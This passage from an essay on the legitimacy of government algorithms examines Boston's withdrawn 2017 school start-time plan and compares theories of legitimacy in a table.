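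The public can also reject a system that is accurate and lawful. Boston's school timetable is a close example, although it was a plan for a whole city, not a ruling on individuals. In December 2017 the school district approved in principle a timetable designed with an algorithm from a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. According to GBH's *Boston Public Schools Reverses Decision to Change Start Times* (2017), the plan was meant to give high school students more sleep, and younger children would have had to start earlier to keep transport costs down. CBS News' *Boston Schools Cancel New Start Times After Protests* reports that some elementary schools would have started about two hours earlier. Parents objected that they would have to pay for more after-school care, and the superintendent withdrew the plan that month.

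| View | A majority approves, but a few bear the harm | The public rejects an accurate, lawful system |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance justifies automation | Justified | Not justified until opinion changes |
| Agencies must keep their expertise and flexibility | Depends on whether officials understand the system and can correct it | Can be justified if officials understand the system and can correct it |
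| Legitimacy is recognition by those subject to the power | Doubtful, because most of the few reject it | Lacking, and the authority should find out why |
| Power must come from citizens as equals | Legitimate if the few had an equal say, though it may still be unjust | Can be legitimate, and citizens can vote to end it |

The argument from acceptance is weakest in the welfare case, because it counts the approval of people who will never receive a wrongful refusal and who may approve partly because they misjudge what claimants want. In terms of König's distinction, the majority is accepting a system for society, while the claimants are rejecting decisions about themselves. Under the democratic view, claimants have a right to take part, but they can still lose the vote, so they also need legal rights that a majority cannot easily remove, such as those the South African High Court relied on.

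Abiri would treat the resistance in Boston as a sign that authorisation, reasons or a chance to object may be missing, rather than as proof that the public misunderstood a good plan. Some evidence supports this reading. The consultation reached about 10,000 students, relatives and staff, but according to The Regulatory Review's *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (2019), it did not make clear how the new start times would affect students' schedules. Many families, like the people who answered Ofqual's consultation, had been asked about an aim before they could see how it would disadvantage them.

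But protesters are not the whole public. Teenagers who would have slept longer had less reason to demonstrate than parents who faced new childcare bills. If protests were enough to make a plan illegitimate, the best-organised group would have a veto. The superintendent may have been wise to withdraw the timetable, but the protests alone don't prove that he had no right to introduce it.

Boston did continue to use the team's bus-routing algorithm, which had cut the bus fleet by 7 per cent in the summer of 2017, as *Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies* reports. One of the algorithm's designers later worked on school start times in San Francisco, a project that the University of Virginia's Darden School of Business describes as a success. By then, California had passed a law against very early starts for older pupils. The software there helped to carry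 out a goal that elected legislators had already chosen, but one success cannot show that families accepted the result for that reason.
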